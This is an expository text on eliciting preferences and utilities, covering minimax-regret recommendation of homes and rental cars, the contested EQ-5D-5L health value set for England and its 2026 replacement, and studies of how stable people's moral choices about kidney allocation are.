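| A | $400 | $250 | $250 |
| B | $450 | $450 | $450 |
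| C | $350 | $150 | $0 |
| D | $400 | $400 | $250 |

Home C is now better than each of the others by at least $50 a month, whatever the exact values of x and y. The program can stop, although it has only narrowed x and y to ranges of $200 each. It also doesn't need the global questions that put different factors on one scale, because its questions are already about dollars.

If the second answer had been no, the program would have switched to home A, with a largest regret of $50. Whether it should then ask more depends on the stopping rule. Boutilier and colleagues set an acceptable level of regret in advance and ask questions until the largest regret falls below it. They also mention continuing until regret reaches zero, or stopping when further improvement is worth less than the effort of another answer. In practice, the student may end the process by accepting a home.

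A limit on the largest regret is a strong guarantee, but reaching it can take many questions. The $50 loss would occur only if y were exactly 200, and A is the best home for most of the remaining values. A program that reduces the largest regret to zero may therefore ask questions that hardly improve the average result.

The program could also have asked the student to choose between B and C directly. Choosing C would rule out every function in which x exceeds y by more than 50, including the one that caused the largest regret. This cuts the square along a diagonal instead of down the middle. The student may find this comparison easier than a question about dollar amounts, but the remaining set has a less regular shape, which makes the calculations harder.

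Many websites show several homes at once and let the user pick one. Viappiani and Boutilier proved that the best set of homes to recommend is also a best possible question to ask next, whether the system uses probabilities or minimax regret. For that next step, the website therefore doesn't have to choose between showing homes the user will like and showing homes whose comparison will be informative.

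The three flights show why the two goals coincide. Flight C has the highest expected utility on its own. But if the program can show two flights, it should show A and B, because the traveller will choose A under u₁ and B under u₂. That pair has an expected utility of 500, compared with 480 for A and C and 440 for B and C. The traveller's choice between A and B also reveals which utility function is correct.

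### How many questions simulated customers needed

Boutilier and colleagues tested several ways of choosing questions on problems much larger than the one with four homes. In their car-rental problem, which had 150 unknown utility numbers, 45 simulated customers answered bound questions like the two about the homes. At the start, the recommended car's utility could be about 18% below the best car's. When they chose questions with the current solution strategy, this gap fell below 2% after 80 questions and almost to zero within 160.

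Eighty answers is about one for every two unknown numbers. Asking five bound questions about each number, as in the flight example, would have taken 750 questions. In a house-buying problem, the same strategy reduced the largest regret from 40% to under 5% in about 120 questions.

The researchers compared the current solution strategy with a simpler one that always halves the widest remaining range. The simpler strategy has a mathematical guarantee that, with n unknown numbers, each round of n questions at least halves an upper limit on the regret. With 150 numbers, reducing that limit to an eighth of its starting value could take 450 questions. The simpler strategy performed poorly in the car-rental test because its questions covered combinations of features that no available car had. The current solution strategy has no comparable guarantee, but it concentrates on the cars still in contention.

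In the car-rental problem, the current solution strategy took 83 seconds on average to find the next question, which is too long for a customer to wait. When the researchers stopped the calculation after five seconds, its questions were almost as good. A rougher strategy took a tenth of a second per question and also worked very well. It asked about the car that would be best if every uncertain number were as high as possible and the car that would be best if they were all as low as possible.

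These tests mostly ignored the problem of putting factors on one scale. In *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, first presented in 2007, Braziunas and Boutilier (2012) added the local and global questions that GAI theory requires. They returned to their earlier car-rental problem, which has 378 utility numbers, and also used a database of 186 apartments, whose eight attributes in five factors required 156 numbers.

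In the car-rental problem, the largest regret fell from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions, even when the program asked only local ones. Regret also fell steeply at first in the apartment search. Only the strategies that included global questions reduced regret to zero. Local comparisons without any bound questions did less well overall, but they were very effective for about the first ten answers. A program could therefore begin with the easiest questions and save the difficult ones for users who want a strict guarantee.

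However, the local questions were helped by upper and lower limits on the importance of each factor, which the program had from the start. The researchers had drawn these limits at random around the simulated customer's utilities. A real system would have to get them some other way, and if they were wrong, the guarantee would be wrong too.

### What people made of it

Boutilier's 2009 presentation summarises a user study with Braziunas that was then under review and was almost certainly the UTPREF study. According to the summary, people found minimax regret understandable and reasonably intuitive, and were very satisfied with the interaction. The system found near-optimal choices with much less time and effort than people needed to search even a small database themselves. People accepted some types of question more readily than others.

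The presentation also gives the example of an apartment search with 100 apartments, nine attributes and seven factors. A person could read 100 listings in an afternoon, so the reported saving is notable. Searching a larger database by hand would take longer, but the number of questions depends mainly on how many homes remain serious candidates and how many uncertain numbers distinguish them.

Boutilier concludes from the study that additive models are not realistic, but that the machinery needed to elicit GAI models soundly is "overkill". A program might therefore keep a table for each group of interacting attributes but ask simpler questions about it, without holding fixed every attribute that could interfere. This will cause some errors in the numbers, but as the four homes show, an error matters only if it is large enough to change the recommendation. Many errors are too small to do that,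 but some do, such as the one that led the additive program to book a delayed business flight.

### When an answer is wrong

The strongest results above come from simulated customers who never made mistakes, and many methods based on minimax regret assume that real people don't make them either. One wrong answer permanently rules out the true utility function under that assumption, as with the flights.

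Suppose living near campus is worth $350 a month to the student, and a private bathroom is worth $250. Home B is then worth $150 a month more than A, C is worth $100 more and D is worth $200 more. The student misreads the first question and answers no, then answers the second correctly. The program recommends C and reports a largest regret of zero, but the student would have been $100 a month better off in D.

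More questions would not have exposed the mistake, because these strategies, like the earlier car-rental program, never include a question whose answer could contradict a previous one. After the first answer, the program would ask only whether x was above some value below 200, and the student could truthfully say yes every time. Boutilier and colleagues say that robustness to users' errors is critical if such tools are to be widely used.

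Mistakes are also likely in a long series of questions. If each answer has an independent 95% chance of being correct, the chance of answering 40 questions without an error is about 13%, and for 80 questions it is less than 2%. Many of these errors will be harmless. If living near campus were worth $210 to the student, answering no would be wrong, but C would still be the best home. A misreading like the one above can do much more harm.

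One remedy is to lower the probability of functions that conflict with an answer instead of removing them. This is Bayesian updating, the method used in the flight example. Suppose all values of x and y in the square are equally likely at first, and each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong. After the student's two answers, the program still recommends C, but it assigns a 10% probability to living near campus being worth more than $200.

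If the program repeats the question about the campus and the student now says yes, that probability rises to 50%. A second yes raises it to 90%, and the program switches to D, the correct choice. But a program that looks only one question ahead would not repeat the question, because C would still rank first after a single yes. It would stop at C, even though two more answers could have corrected the mistake.

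Bayesian methods need a model of how people make mistakes. Viappiani and Boutilier consider one in which the chance of error is the same for every question, and another in which people make more mistakes when the options are close in value, as in the Bradley–Terry model. They find that their result about sets of recommendations holds up under both kinds of error. The program also needs initial probabilities for the possible utility functions, a requirement minimax regret was meant to avoid.

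Another remedy keeps minimax regret but allows for a fixed number of flipped answers. If the program allows one, it removes only functions that contradict at least two answers. After the student's answers about the campus and the bathroom, three quarters of the square remain instead of one quarter. The program still recommends C, but C's largest regret is now $150, which is more than the $100 that the student actually loses. To bring the largest regret back to zero, the student would have to answer both questions the same way twice, giving four answers instead of two. The program must also set the number of flipped answers in advance, and if the student makes more mistakes than that, the guarantee fails again.

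Neither remedy has become universal. A method for eliciting utility published in June 2026 still assumes error-free answers.

Both also work best when mistakes are independent, and neither will catch a student who misunderstands "near campus" the same way every time. Bound questions have a similar weakness when they ask people to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. *A Study in Preference Elicitation under Uncertainty*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, notes that the standard process assumes people choose between gambles according to expected utility, but psychologists have strong evidence that people may systematically deviate from it. For example, people often treat a small probability as if it were larger. Someone who does so consistently will pass every check for contradictions, yet the program will calculate the wrong utility. Direct comparisons and questions about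 dollar amounts avoid this error because they contain no gambles.

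## Valuing health states: 3,125 outcomes from a few interview questions

A rental site can advise a student using that student's own preferences, but a health service has to choose treatments for millions of people, so it asks a sample of the public and applies one utility function to everyone. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) assesses whether new treatments are worth their price. Its preferred measure of adults' quality of life is a short questionnaire called the EQ-5D.

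The questionnaire covers five attributes of health: mobility, self-care (such as washing and dressing), usual activities (such as work and housework), pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. In the newer version, the EQ-5D-5L, patients choose one of five levels for each, from no problems to extreme problems. That makes 5⁵ = 3,125 outcomes, or health states. Each state has a five-digit code, from 11111 for full health to 55555 for the worst state. A patient in state 23245 has slight problems with mobility, moderate problems with self-care, slight problems with usual activities, severe pain or discomfort, and extreme anxiety or depression.

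To compare a migraine drug with a cancer drug, NICE needs a value for every health state, and the complete list of these values is called a value set. Full health is valued at 1, a state as bad as being dead at 0, and a state worse than being dead below 0. Multiplying the value of a state by the years a patient spends in it gives quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), so four years at 0.5 count as two QALYs. NICE then looks at how much a new treatment costs for each QALY it adds.

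### Trading years of life for better health

Devlin, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Valuing health‐related quality of life*, produced the first EQ-5D-5L value set for England, mainly using the time trade-off. In this method, the interviewer asks the respondent to compare living for ten years in some health state and then dying with living a shorter life in full health. The software varies the length of the healthy life until the respondent considers the two lives about equally good. The value of the state is the number of healthy years divided by ten, so someone who finds five healthy years as good as ten years in the state values it at 0.5.

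Some states are so bad that a respondent would rather die now than spend ten years in them. For these states, the software adds ten years of full health to the start of both lives, which gives the respondent more time to trade away. The value becomes (t − 10)/10, where t is the length of the healthy life, so a t of 5 gives a value of −0.5. The lowest possible value is −1, when t is 0 and the respondent has no time left to give up.

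A time trade-off involves no gambles, but the answer also depends on how the respondent feels about death. Someone who strongly prefers a long life will give high values even to severe health states.

Devlin and colleagues added a simpler task in which respondents saw two health states and chose the better one. These comparisons show how much the attributes matter relative to each other, but not how close any state is in value to being dead, because neither option mentions death or length of life.

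### Twenty numbers for 3,125 states

Interviewers visited 996 people at home between November 2012 and May 2013. Each interview took around 45 minutes. Every selected address received six first-class stamps, whether or not anyone there took part. Each person valued ten states by time trade-off and made seven comparisons, which gave almost 17,000 answers.

The time trade-offs covered 86 states. Each person valued the worst state, one of the five mildest, and eight others from one of ten sets, so about 100 people valued each of those 80 other states. Nobody valued the remaining 3,039 states this way.

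An additive utility function, which sums one score per attribute, supplied the missing values. Each of the five attributes has five levels, and "no problems" subtracts nothing, so each attribute needs four estimates, for a total of 20.

| Amount subtracted from 1 | Slight | Moderate | Severe | Extreme or unable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility | 0.058 | 0.076 | 0.207 | 0.274 |
| Self-care | 0.050 | 0.080 | 0.164 | 0.203 |
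| Usual activities | 0.050 | 0.063 | 0.162 | 0.184 |
| Pain or discomfort | 0.063 | 0.084 | 0.276 | 0.335 |
| Anxiety or depression | 0.078 | 0.104 | 0.285 | 0.289 |

The value of state 23245 is 1 − (0.058 + 0.080 + 0.050 + 0.276 + 0.289) = 0.247. If a drug reduces this patient's pain from severe to slight, the value rises by 0.276 − 0.063 = 0.213, to 0.460. Ten years of that relief are worth 2.13 QALYs.

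Devlin and colleagues cite earlier research in which about 100 valuations of a state gave a reasonably precise average. At that rate, valuing all 3,125 states directly would take 312,500 time trade-offs and more than 31,000 respondents, about thirty times the number in the study.

Ten valuations and seven comparisons are too few to determine one person's 20 numbers, so the study never learned any individual's utility function. *Exploring health preference heterogeneity in the UK* (Schneider et al., 2024) notes that standard methods need large samples because they collect so little information from each person, and cites an estimate that a model with 20 coefficients requires about 1,000 people. The study's values are averages, and people varied widely around them, especially for severe states. The final model allowed for three groups who gave the attributes the same relative importance but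 differed in how steeply their values fell as health got worse. It then averaged the groups into the single table above.

Additivity also means that relief from severe pain is worth the same to someone who is otherwise healthy as to someone who can't walk or wash. Devlin and colleagues tested models with interactions between attributes and found they fitted no better. The value set for the older three-level questionnaire, which has only 243 states, did include an interaction, which subtracted a further 0.269 from any state with an extreme problem on at least one attribute.

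### What the reviewers found

Because a value set can affect hundreds of decisions, the UK's Department of Health and Social Care commissioned an independent review of the data and the computer code. In *The EQ-5D-5L value set for England*, Hernandez Alava, Pudney and Wailoo (2020) reported that both the answers and the statistical model fell short of what decision makers need.

Devlin and colleagues had already excluded 23 people who gave all ten states the same value and 61 who valued the worst state no lower than the mildest one they saw. The reviewers found many other suspicious patterns in the answers of the remaining 912 people.

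| Pattern in a person's ten time trade-offs | Share of the 912 people |
|---|---|
| Valued at least one other state below the worst state | 26% |
| Gave fewer than five different values | 26% |
| Gave only whole numbers of years | 35% |
| Valued a state no higher than one that was logically worse, at least once | 92% |
| Was inconsistent in this way in more than 20% of tasks | 47% |

A state is logically worse than another if it is worse on at least one attribute and better on none. No reasonable preference would put 55555 above any other state, so the 26% in the first row made errors. The other rows are harder to interpret, because a person may round an answer or consider two states equally bad.

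Over half the participants said they had difficulty deciding when the two lives were equal, and almost half found the comparisons hard. But people who reported difficulty with the time trade-offs were less likely to show most of the suspicious patterns. The reviewers suggest that these people were taking the task seriously, while some who found it easy were giving whatever answer ended it soonest. If so, dropping everyone who reported difficulty would remove some of the best respondents.

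The reviewers had almost no way to check the comparison answers for mistakes, because the designers had left out every pair in which one state was logically worse. The answers to those pairs would have been obvious and added little information. In the rental searches, too, choosing questions for efficiency had removed the chance to catch mistakes.

Some errors were systematic. Devlin and colleagues found that the share of states valued as worse than dead varied with the interviewer. When they estimated the 20 numbers without restrictions, some worse levels of a problem received better values than milder ones, so they required the model to keep the levels in order. The published table is consistent partly because of this requirement. Extreme anxiety or depression subtracts only 0.004 more than severe anxiety or depression, and the reviewers mention concerns that English speakers may not clearly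 distinguish "severe" from "extreme".

The additive structure can spread such errors. Each of the 20 numbers enters the value of 625 states, so a mistake in the number for severe pain affects a fifth of the value set. If many respondents share a misunderstanding, the estimates will reflect it. Splitting up the states greatly reduced the number of answers needed, but it could not correct poor answers.

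### The original authors' reply

van Hout, Mulhern and colleagues (2020), the team behind the value set, replied in an article also titled *The EQ-5D-5L Value Set for England*. They rejected the reviewers' complaint that the time trade-offs covered under 3% of the states, because the study only had to estimate 20 numbers. This is a good answer if the additive model is right. However, if any two attributes could interact at any combination of levels, there would be 160 more numbers to estimate, and time trade-offs for 86 states can't determine that many.

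They also argued that many of the "problematic" answers could be real preferences. A person may consider slight trouble with walking worse than full health but be unwilling to give up six months of life, the smallest step in the task, to avoid it. Another may value both 44444 and 55555 at −1 because the scale goes no lower. Rounding to whole years does little harm if people round up about as often as down.

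The two sides disagreed about whether the newer study's answers were worse than those behind the older value set. The reviewers found that 47% of its respondents were inconsistent in more than a fifth of their tasks, against 24% in the older study. Van Hout and colleagues used a narrower definition of inconsistency and still found at least one in 57% of respondents, against 75% in the older study. They counted everyone interviewed, while the reviewers counted only the people whose answers each study had used in its model. These differences make it hard to say which study had better data.

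To show that these errors had not biased the averages, van Hout and colleagues plotted the differences between people's answers and the model's predictions, which were spread almost symmetrically around zero. This is weak evidence, because they had fitted the model to the same answers. If most respondents shared a bias, the predictions would shift with it and the differences could still look symmetric.

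Their better evidence is that the two kinds of question gave similar results. The table below uses the simplest model Devlin and colleagues fitted, which has one weight per attribute, and shows each weight as a share of the total.

| | Time trade-off | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Mobility | 18% | 21% |
| Self-care | 14% | 15% |
| Usual activities | 16% | 13% |
| Pain or discomfort | 26% | 26% |
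| Anxiety or depression | 25% | 25% |

Careless answers to two different tasks would be unlikely to produce such similar weights, so the study probably measured the relative importance of the attributes fairly well. But the comparisons can't confirm how much better or worse each state is than being dead, and QALYs depend on that. The value set relied on the time trade-offs alone for this.

It also relied on judgments about what respondents meant. Respondents gave slight mobility problems alone an average value of 0.89, but the value set gives 0.942. Curing the problem for a year is worth 0.11 QALYs by the first figure and about half as much by the second. Van Hout and colleagues defend the adjustment by arguing that nobody can give a value above 1, so mistakes about mild states mostly pull the average down. The reviewers reply that the model treats an answer of 1 as if the true value could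 be higher, which is impossible, and so overvalues mild states. The median answer was 0.95, close to the published value. The answers alone can't show which side is right, because a careless low value looks the same as a sincere one.

The reviewers also reported that the program estimating the model did not produce stable results, even when they ran it much longer. The authors replied that several other statistical methods had given very similar values.

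NICE commissioned four more expert reports. In one of them, *Expert evaluation of EQ-5D-5L* (2019), Fiebig thought that resolving the dispute would probably require "some sensible middle ground". NICE's position statement, *Use of the EQ-5D-5L value set for England* (2017, last updated October 2019), instead advises against using the value set because of concerns about both the data and the modelling. Companies with EQ-5D-5L data had to convert their results to the older value set, which came from interviews in 1993. Van Hout and colleagues objected that the older value set had itself never gone through a formal quality review.

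### The replacement

EuroQol, the organisation behind the questionnaire, had also found major problems in early studies. According to Hernandez Alava and colleagues, these led to a one-year halt in developing new value sets and substantial changes to the interview method. For *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, Rowen and colleagues (2026) then started again, interviewing 1,200 adults from all four UK nations between January and September 2023, 92% of them by video call.

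Each person again valued ten states by time trade-off, this time from a list of 102, but made no paired comparisons, so each gave ten answers instead of 17. Most of the extra effort went into improving the answers and catching bad ones early. Participants could point out values they would reconsider, and the researchers excluded those. An independent team checked the data at five points during the study, and the researchers chose the final model by criteria they had set in advance. Rowen and colleagues report that the data met their quality standards, though no single model could account for every feature of the answers.

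The worst state now has a value of −0.567, compared with −0.285 in the rejected value set and −0.594 in the one from the 1990s. The new and rejected values differ by 0.28, even though both come from large studies of the same questionnaire. Some of that difference may come from the sample, the passage of ten years or the choice of model, so it doesn't measure how wrong the earlier answers were.

The new value set gives most states higher values than the one from the 1990s, though its range is almost the same. Suppose the value of a state rises from 0.4 to 0.5. A drug that gives a patient one more year in that state now adds 0.5 QALYs instead of 0.4. But a drug that restores a patient from that state to full health for a year now adds only 0.5 QALYs instead of 0.6.

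Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026), in *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, recalculated 39 past NICE decisions with the new values. For the 17 decisions about cancer treatments, the cost per QALY fell by 11% on average. For the 11 about non-cancer treatments that improved quality of life without extending life, the cost rose by 61%.

NICE proposed adopting the new values in April 2026. Its *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) acknowledges that people with certain chronic and disabling conditions could lose out, because their treatments may look less cost-effective. NICE confirmed the change on 27 August 2026 (Lamb, 2026, *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry). Under the April proposal, the new values apply only to evaluations that begin after the change, and NICE won't reopen earlier decisions just to use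 them.

Even a well-run interview may ask the wrong question. A time trade-off asks people about their own health, but NICE has to decide how to share a limited budget among patients. *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from the Office of Health Economics, a research organisation, notes that these questions can have different answers. When asked how the health service should treat people near the end of life, many members of the public put better quality of life ahead of more time. The new value set, built from people's answers about their own health, tends to favour treatments that extend life.

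## Choosing who gets a kidney: the same moral question asked again

The people who valued health states gave all their answers in one interview, so the researchers couldn't tell whether people's answers would have changed a week later. A group of researchers centred on Duke University has tested this with a harder question: which of two patients should get the only available kidney? The researchers want algorithms that allocate kidneys to reflect people's moral values.

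Many patients who need a kidney have a friend or relative who is willing to donate but medically incompatible. A kidney exchange lets such pairs swap donors. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor of type B, while two other patients have type B and donors of type A. The first pair can swap with either of the others, but the remaining type B patient will go without a kidney. Both swaps give two transplants, so if an algorithm only maximises the number of transplants, its choice between them may depend on a detail of the software.

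Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used people's moral judgments to break such ties.

### Eight patients and 28 comparisons

Freedman and colleagues first asked 100 people online which patient attributes a kidney policy morally ought to consider, and which it ought not to. Age received 80 mentions as something to consider, although the instructions had given it as an example. Health problems linked to behaviour, such as drinking, received 53, and other health problems 44. The researchers kept these three attributes and gave each two possible values, which makes eight types of patient.

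Another 289 people then compared every pair of types. Each made 28 comparisons for one dollar, or less than four cents per answer. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the 8,092 answers.

| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other illness | Share of comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 drink a month | None | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
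| 30 | 5 drinks a day | None | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | None | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | None | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

In this version of the model, the probability of choosing one patient over another is the first patient's score divided by the sum of the two scores. The top patient should therefore be chosen over the second 81% of the time (1/1.236). As with the chatbot answers, these scores don't show how much a choice matters.

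The algorithm works in two steps. It first finds the largest possible number of transplants, considering only the patients' medical compatibility. Then, among the solutions with that many transplants, it picks the one whose patients have the highest total score. It never gives up a transplant to help a preferred patient, because nobody in the survey had to weigh one patient against two.

Freedman and colleagues ran 20 simulations of five years of daily matching. Without the scores, the algorithm found a match for about 62% of patients of every type. With the scores, the overall match rate was about the same, but the algorithm matched the most preferred type nearly twice as often as the least preferred. Almost all of the difference was among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB.

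The researchers then replaced the scores with nearly equal ones, from 1 down to 0.993, that kept the patients in the same order. The results hardly changed. A ranking was enough here, as it was for the traveller choosing from a list of flights, so errors in the scores matter only if they change the order. Freedman and colleagues don't recommend using their weights in a real exchange. They say patients, donors and doctors should have a say in the weights, and that age would need more than two values.

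### The same patients, days later

Everyone in that survey answered each comparison once. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to complete ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which appeared in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the attributes and the positions of the patients to make the repeats harder to recognise. They analysed the answers of 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second, leaving out anyone who had answered fewer than half of the questions.

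In one of the repeated comparisons, patient A would gain 10 years of life from the transplant, has one elderly dependent, has waited five years, could work 20 hours a week afterwards, and is underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years, has no dependents, has waited three years, could work 40 hours, and is obese. People chose A 53% of the time.

Boerstler and colleagues measured response instability as the share of a person's answers that differed from the choice they made more often. For the comparison above, it averaged 14%. The abstract gives a range of 10–18% for controversial cases, but the detailed results for the four most controversial comparisons are all between 10% and 15%. When almost everyone chose the same patient, instability was 1% or less. Only five of the 52 people in the second study never changed an answer.

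This measure makes people look more consistent than they may seem in practice. Someone who departs from their usual choice 15% of the time will, if asked the same question twice, give different answers about a quarter of the time, because either answer could be the exception.

Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes. In the comparison above, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they didn't. Misclicks are also an unlikely cause, since people in the second study had to confirm each choice and went back to change it less than 2% of the time. The best predictor was how similarly the person valued the two patients. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each attribute and used these weights to score both patients. The smaller the gap between the scores, the more often the person switched. The Bradley–Terry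 model predicts this pattern, but it makes a person's values harder to learn, because choices between closely scored patients reveal the most about how that person trades one attribute off against another.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a similar study with more people and eight attributes. In one comparison, patient A has no children, doesn't drink, has no criminal record and is obese. Patient B has three dependent children, had one drink a day, has committed two serious crimes and is of normal weight. The other four attributes are the same for both. This comparison and five others appeared twice in every session.

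At $12 an hour, a typical 22-minute session cost $4.40, or about seven cents per comparison. Of the 1,227 participants who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions and only 132 completed all five. The results cover only the 404, who may have been more careful than the people who dropped out. Their average instability ranged from 6% to 20% and was higher for comparisons with more trade-offs.

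### What the changes did to predictions

Both teams also fitted a separate model to each session's answers. Boerstler and colleagues found that two models of the same person, from different sessions, chose the same patient in about 80% of all possible comparisons. Models of two different people agreed only slightly less often, about 74% of the time. Some of the disagreement between sessions comes from fitting a model to only 60 answers. When the researchers generated answers from a fixed rule applied without error, the models for different sessions still agreed only 88% of the time.

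In the larger study, models fitted to a person's different sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). Keswani and colleagues then grouped people by how stable their answers and their fitted models were. They trained a model on part of each person's answers and tested it on the rest. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unstable on both measures than for the 147 who were stable on both. For a language model trained on everyone's answers, the gap was only five points, but that model made more errors in every group.

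A higher error rate doesn't show that a model has learned the wrong values. If someone has a fixed preference but answers against it at random 15% of the time, even a perfect model of the preference will mispredict 15% of the answers.

A model that gets worse as its training data ages is better evidence of real change, since random errors of this kind would be just as common a week later as a day later. Keswani and colleagues trained models on a single session and tested them on later ones. For the least stable group, the error rate rose significantly in three of four tests, by a few percentage points. Some people's preferences may therefore have shifted, although growing boredom could produce the same rise.

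### Do people add up points?

These models assume that people give each attribute a weight and add up the results. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 people in the United States about how they decide. Each person received at least 20 dollars and discussed three comparisons, two of them from Boerstler and colleagues' study. Twenty dollars would buy more than 270 answers at seven cents each, but those answers would not include reasons.

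Some participants counted points for each patient. Others used thresholds. Several cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many. One of them said that whether one child or two lose a parent, "the suffering is enormous in both situations". Some cared about time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years. A few let one attribute change the importance of another, considering children only if the patient was young. When participants chose among five descriptions of how they decide, many picked the one about weights, but they could give only relative weights, not precise ones.

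An additive utility function can represent a preference that depends on whether a patient has dependent children but not on how many, because its table can give one, two and three children the same score. A simple weighted sum can't represent this threshold, since it counts the third child as much as the first. If the importance of children depends on the patient's age, the two attributes need a shared table, as in a generalized additive independence (GAI) function.

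Some rules don't fit any utility function. One participant put years of life first and considered dependents only when the years were close. Suppose "close" means a difference of no more than five years.

| Patient | Years of life gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 14 | 1 |
| C | 18 | 0 |

A and B would gain a similar number of years, so this person chooses A, who has more dependents. B and C are also close, so the person chooses B for the same reason. But C would gain eight more years than A, so the person chooses C over A. These preferences form a cycle, so no set of scores can reproduce them. A program that fits scores to them will treat at least one of the three answers as a mistake, even if the person gives the same answer every time.

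Yet weighted sums predict people's choices well. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) built models that can apply a threshold or another simple rule to each attribute before adding up the results. The models can also let one attribute change how the others count, which makes them GAI functions with that attribute in every factor. On the data from Boerstler and colleagues' two studies, these models predicted 90% of the answers not used to fit them, while an ordinary weighted sum predicted 90% in the first study and 89% in the second. The gap was larger for simulated people who followed known rules, where the new models predicted 89% and the weighted sum 85%.

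Freedman and colleagues' data support the same conclusion. The team also fitted a model with just three weights, one for each attribute. Their published table appears to list some of the model's scores beside the wrong patients, but when matched correctly, the scores rank all eight patient types in the same order as before.

One likely reason such different models predict equally well is that most patients in these studies had randomly chosen attributes, so many comparisons had a clear answer that any sensible rule would give. Cousins and colleagues argue that accuracy isn't enough in moral decisions, because people expect an AI system to justify its choice much as a person would. A weighted sum could pick the right patient for a reason that the person being modeled would reject.

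### What a second and third answer buy

The obvious remedy for unstable answers is to ask the same question three times and take the majority answer. Suppose each answer has a 15% chance of being wrong, meaning that it differs from what the person really prefers, and that the errors are independent. The probability that exactly two answers are wrong is 3 × 0.15² × 0.85 = 5.7%, and the probability that all three are wrong is 0.15³ = 0.3%, so the majority is wrong about 6% of the time.

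| Times asked | Majority wrong | Cost at 7 cents per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 7 cents |
| 3 | 6.1% | 21 cents |
| 5 | 2.7% | 35 cents |
| 7 | 1.2% | 49 cents |

Tripling the number of answers removes more than half of the errors. Asking a third time only if the first two answers differ gives the same 6% error rate, but takes 2.26 answers on average instead of three.

The calculation is optimistic because 15% is an average. In one of Boerstler and colleagues' comparisons, 20 people gave the same answer every time, while nine departed from their usual choice more than 30% of the time. Suppose three quarters of people are wrong 5% of the time and the rest are wrong 45% of the time. The average is still 15%, but a majority of three answers is wrong about 11% of the time. Repetition helps least with people who choose almost at random, whose answers most need correcting.

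Errors may also not be independent. Saying that a patient had "5 alcoholic drinks per day" may attract blame that "alcohol dependence" would not. If that wording pushes someone towards the wrong answer, it will probably do so all three times. Suppose it misleads 5% of people every time, and random errors by the others bring the total error rate to 15%. The majority of three answers is then wrong about 8% of the time, and more repetition can't bring that below 5%. The repeat studies couldn't detect such errors because they changed the order of the attributes but not the wording.

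A majority vote also ignores the order of the answers. Consider two people who each answer the same question ten times:

- A A A A A A B B B B
- A B A A B A B A A B

Both chose A six times, so both have an instability of 40% and a majority for A. But the first person seems to have changed their mind after the sixth session, and a system that follows the majority will act on a view this person no longer holds. The same problem occurs with three answers, where someone who says A, A and then B after thinking it over will be recorded as preferring A.

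If the aim is a single ranking for everyone, as in Freedman and colleagues' algorithm, it is usually better to ask more people than to ask the same people again. Suppose 60% of the public really prefer patient A, and everyone errs 15% of the time. A will then win 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 57% of the answers. The errors shrink A's margin but don't change the order, which was all that mattered in the simulations. This works only if people on both sides err about equally often. Asking more people also doesn't help a system meant to follow one person's values, such as a decision aid for a doctor.

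### Noise or a change of mind?

When someone answers the same question differently at different times, a system could follow their most common answer, their latest answer or an earlier one. The right choice depends on why their answers changed.

Most changes can reasonably be treated as noise. They occur mostly in close calls, where the Bradley–Terry model predicts random errors, and someone who goes back and forth between two patients within two weeks has probably not adopted new values each time. Boerstler and colleagues warn against allocating a scarce resource on the basis of "a temporary mood or whim". If so, the majority of a person's answers, or a model fitted to them, is closer to what the person values than any single answer.

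Keswani and colleagues argue that instability is not just random noise, because it is linked to how difficult a comparison is, how many attributes a person uses and how long they deliberate. This argument is weak as it stands, because random errors are also more common when a decision is difficult.

The interviews give better evidence that people sometimes learn. Four of the 20 participants changed their opinion about an attribute while explaining their reasons. One had said that the number of hours a patient could work shouldn't matter but, when faced with two actual profiles, began to see it as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Averaging this person's answers would mix a considered view with one they had just given up.

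Later answers are not always more considered, however. In the larger repeat study, the people with the most stable answers relied increasingly on their most important attribute. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have become tired and stopped reading the other attributes.

Suppose someone choosing between the patient with no criminal record and the patient with three children picks the first in two sessions and the second in the next three. They may have concluded that the children's interests outweigh the second patient's crimes, in which case the system should follow the later answers. But the same record of choices would result if they had merely stopped reading past the number of children, and then the earlier answers would be better.

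Boerstler and colleagues also suggest that the person may consider the two patients equally deserving. A different answer the second time would then reflect neither an error to average away nor a new view to respect. The system could treat the comparison as a tie, although the result would still matter to the patients.

Existing methods for training AI systems on changing preferences each assume in advance why the preferences change. Some give more weight to recent answers, which suits people who are learning. Others treat inconsistent answers as errors, which suits people who are careless or tired. Keswani and colleagues found signs of several kinds of change in one dataset and conclude that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well as their choices.

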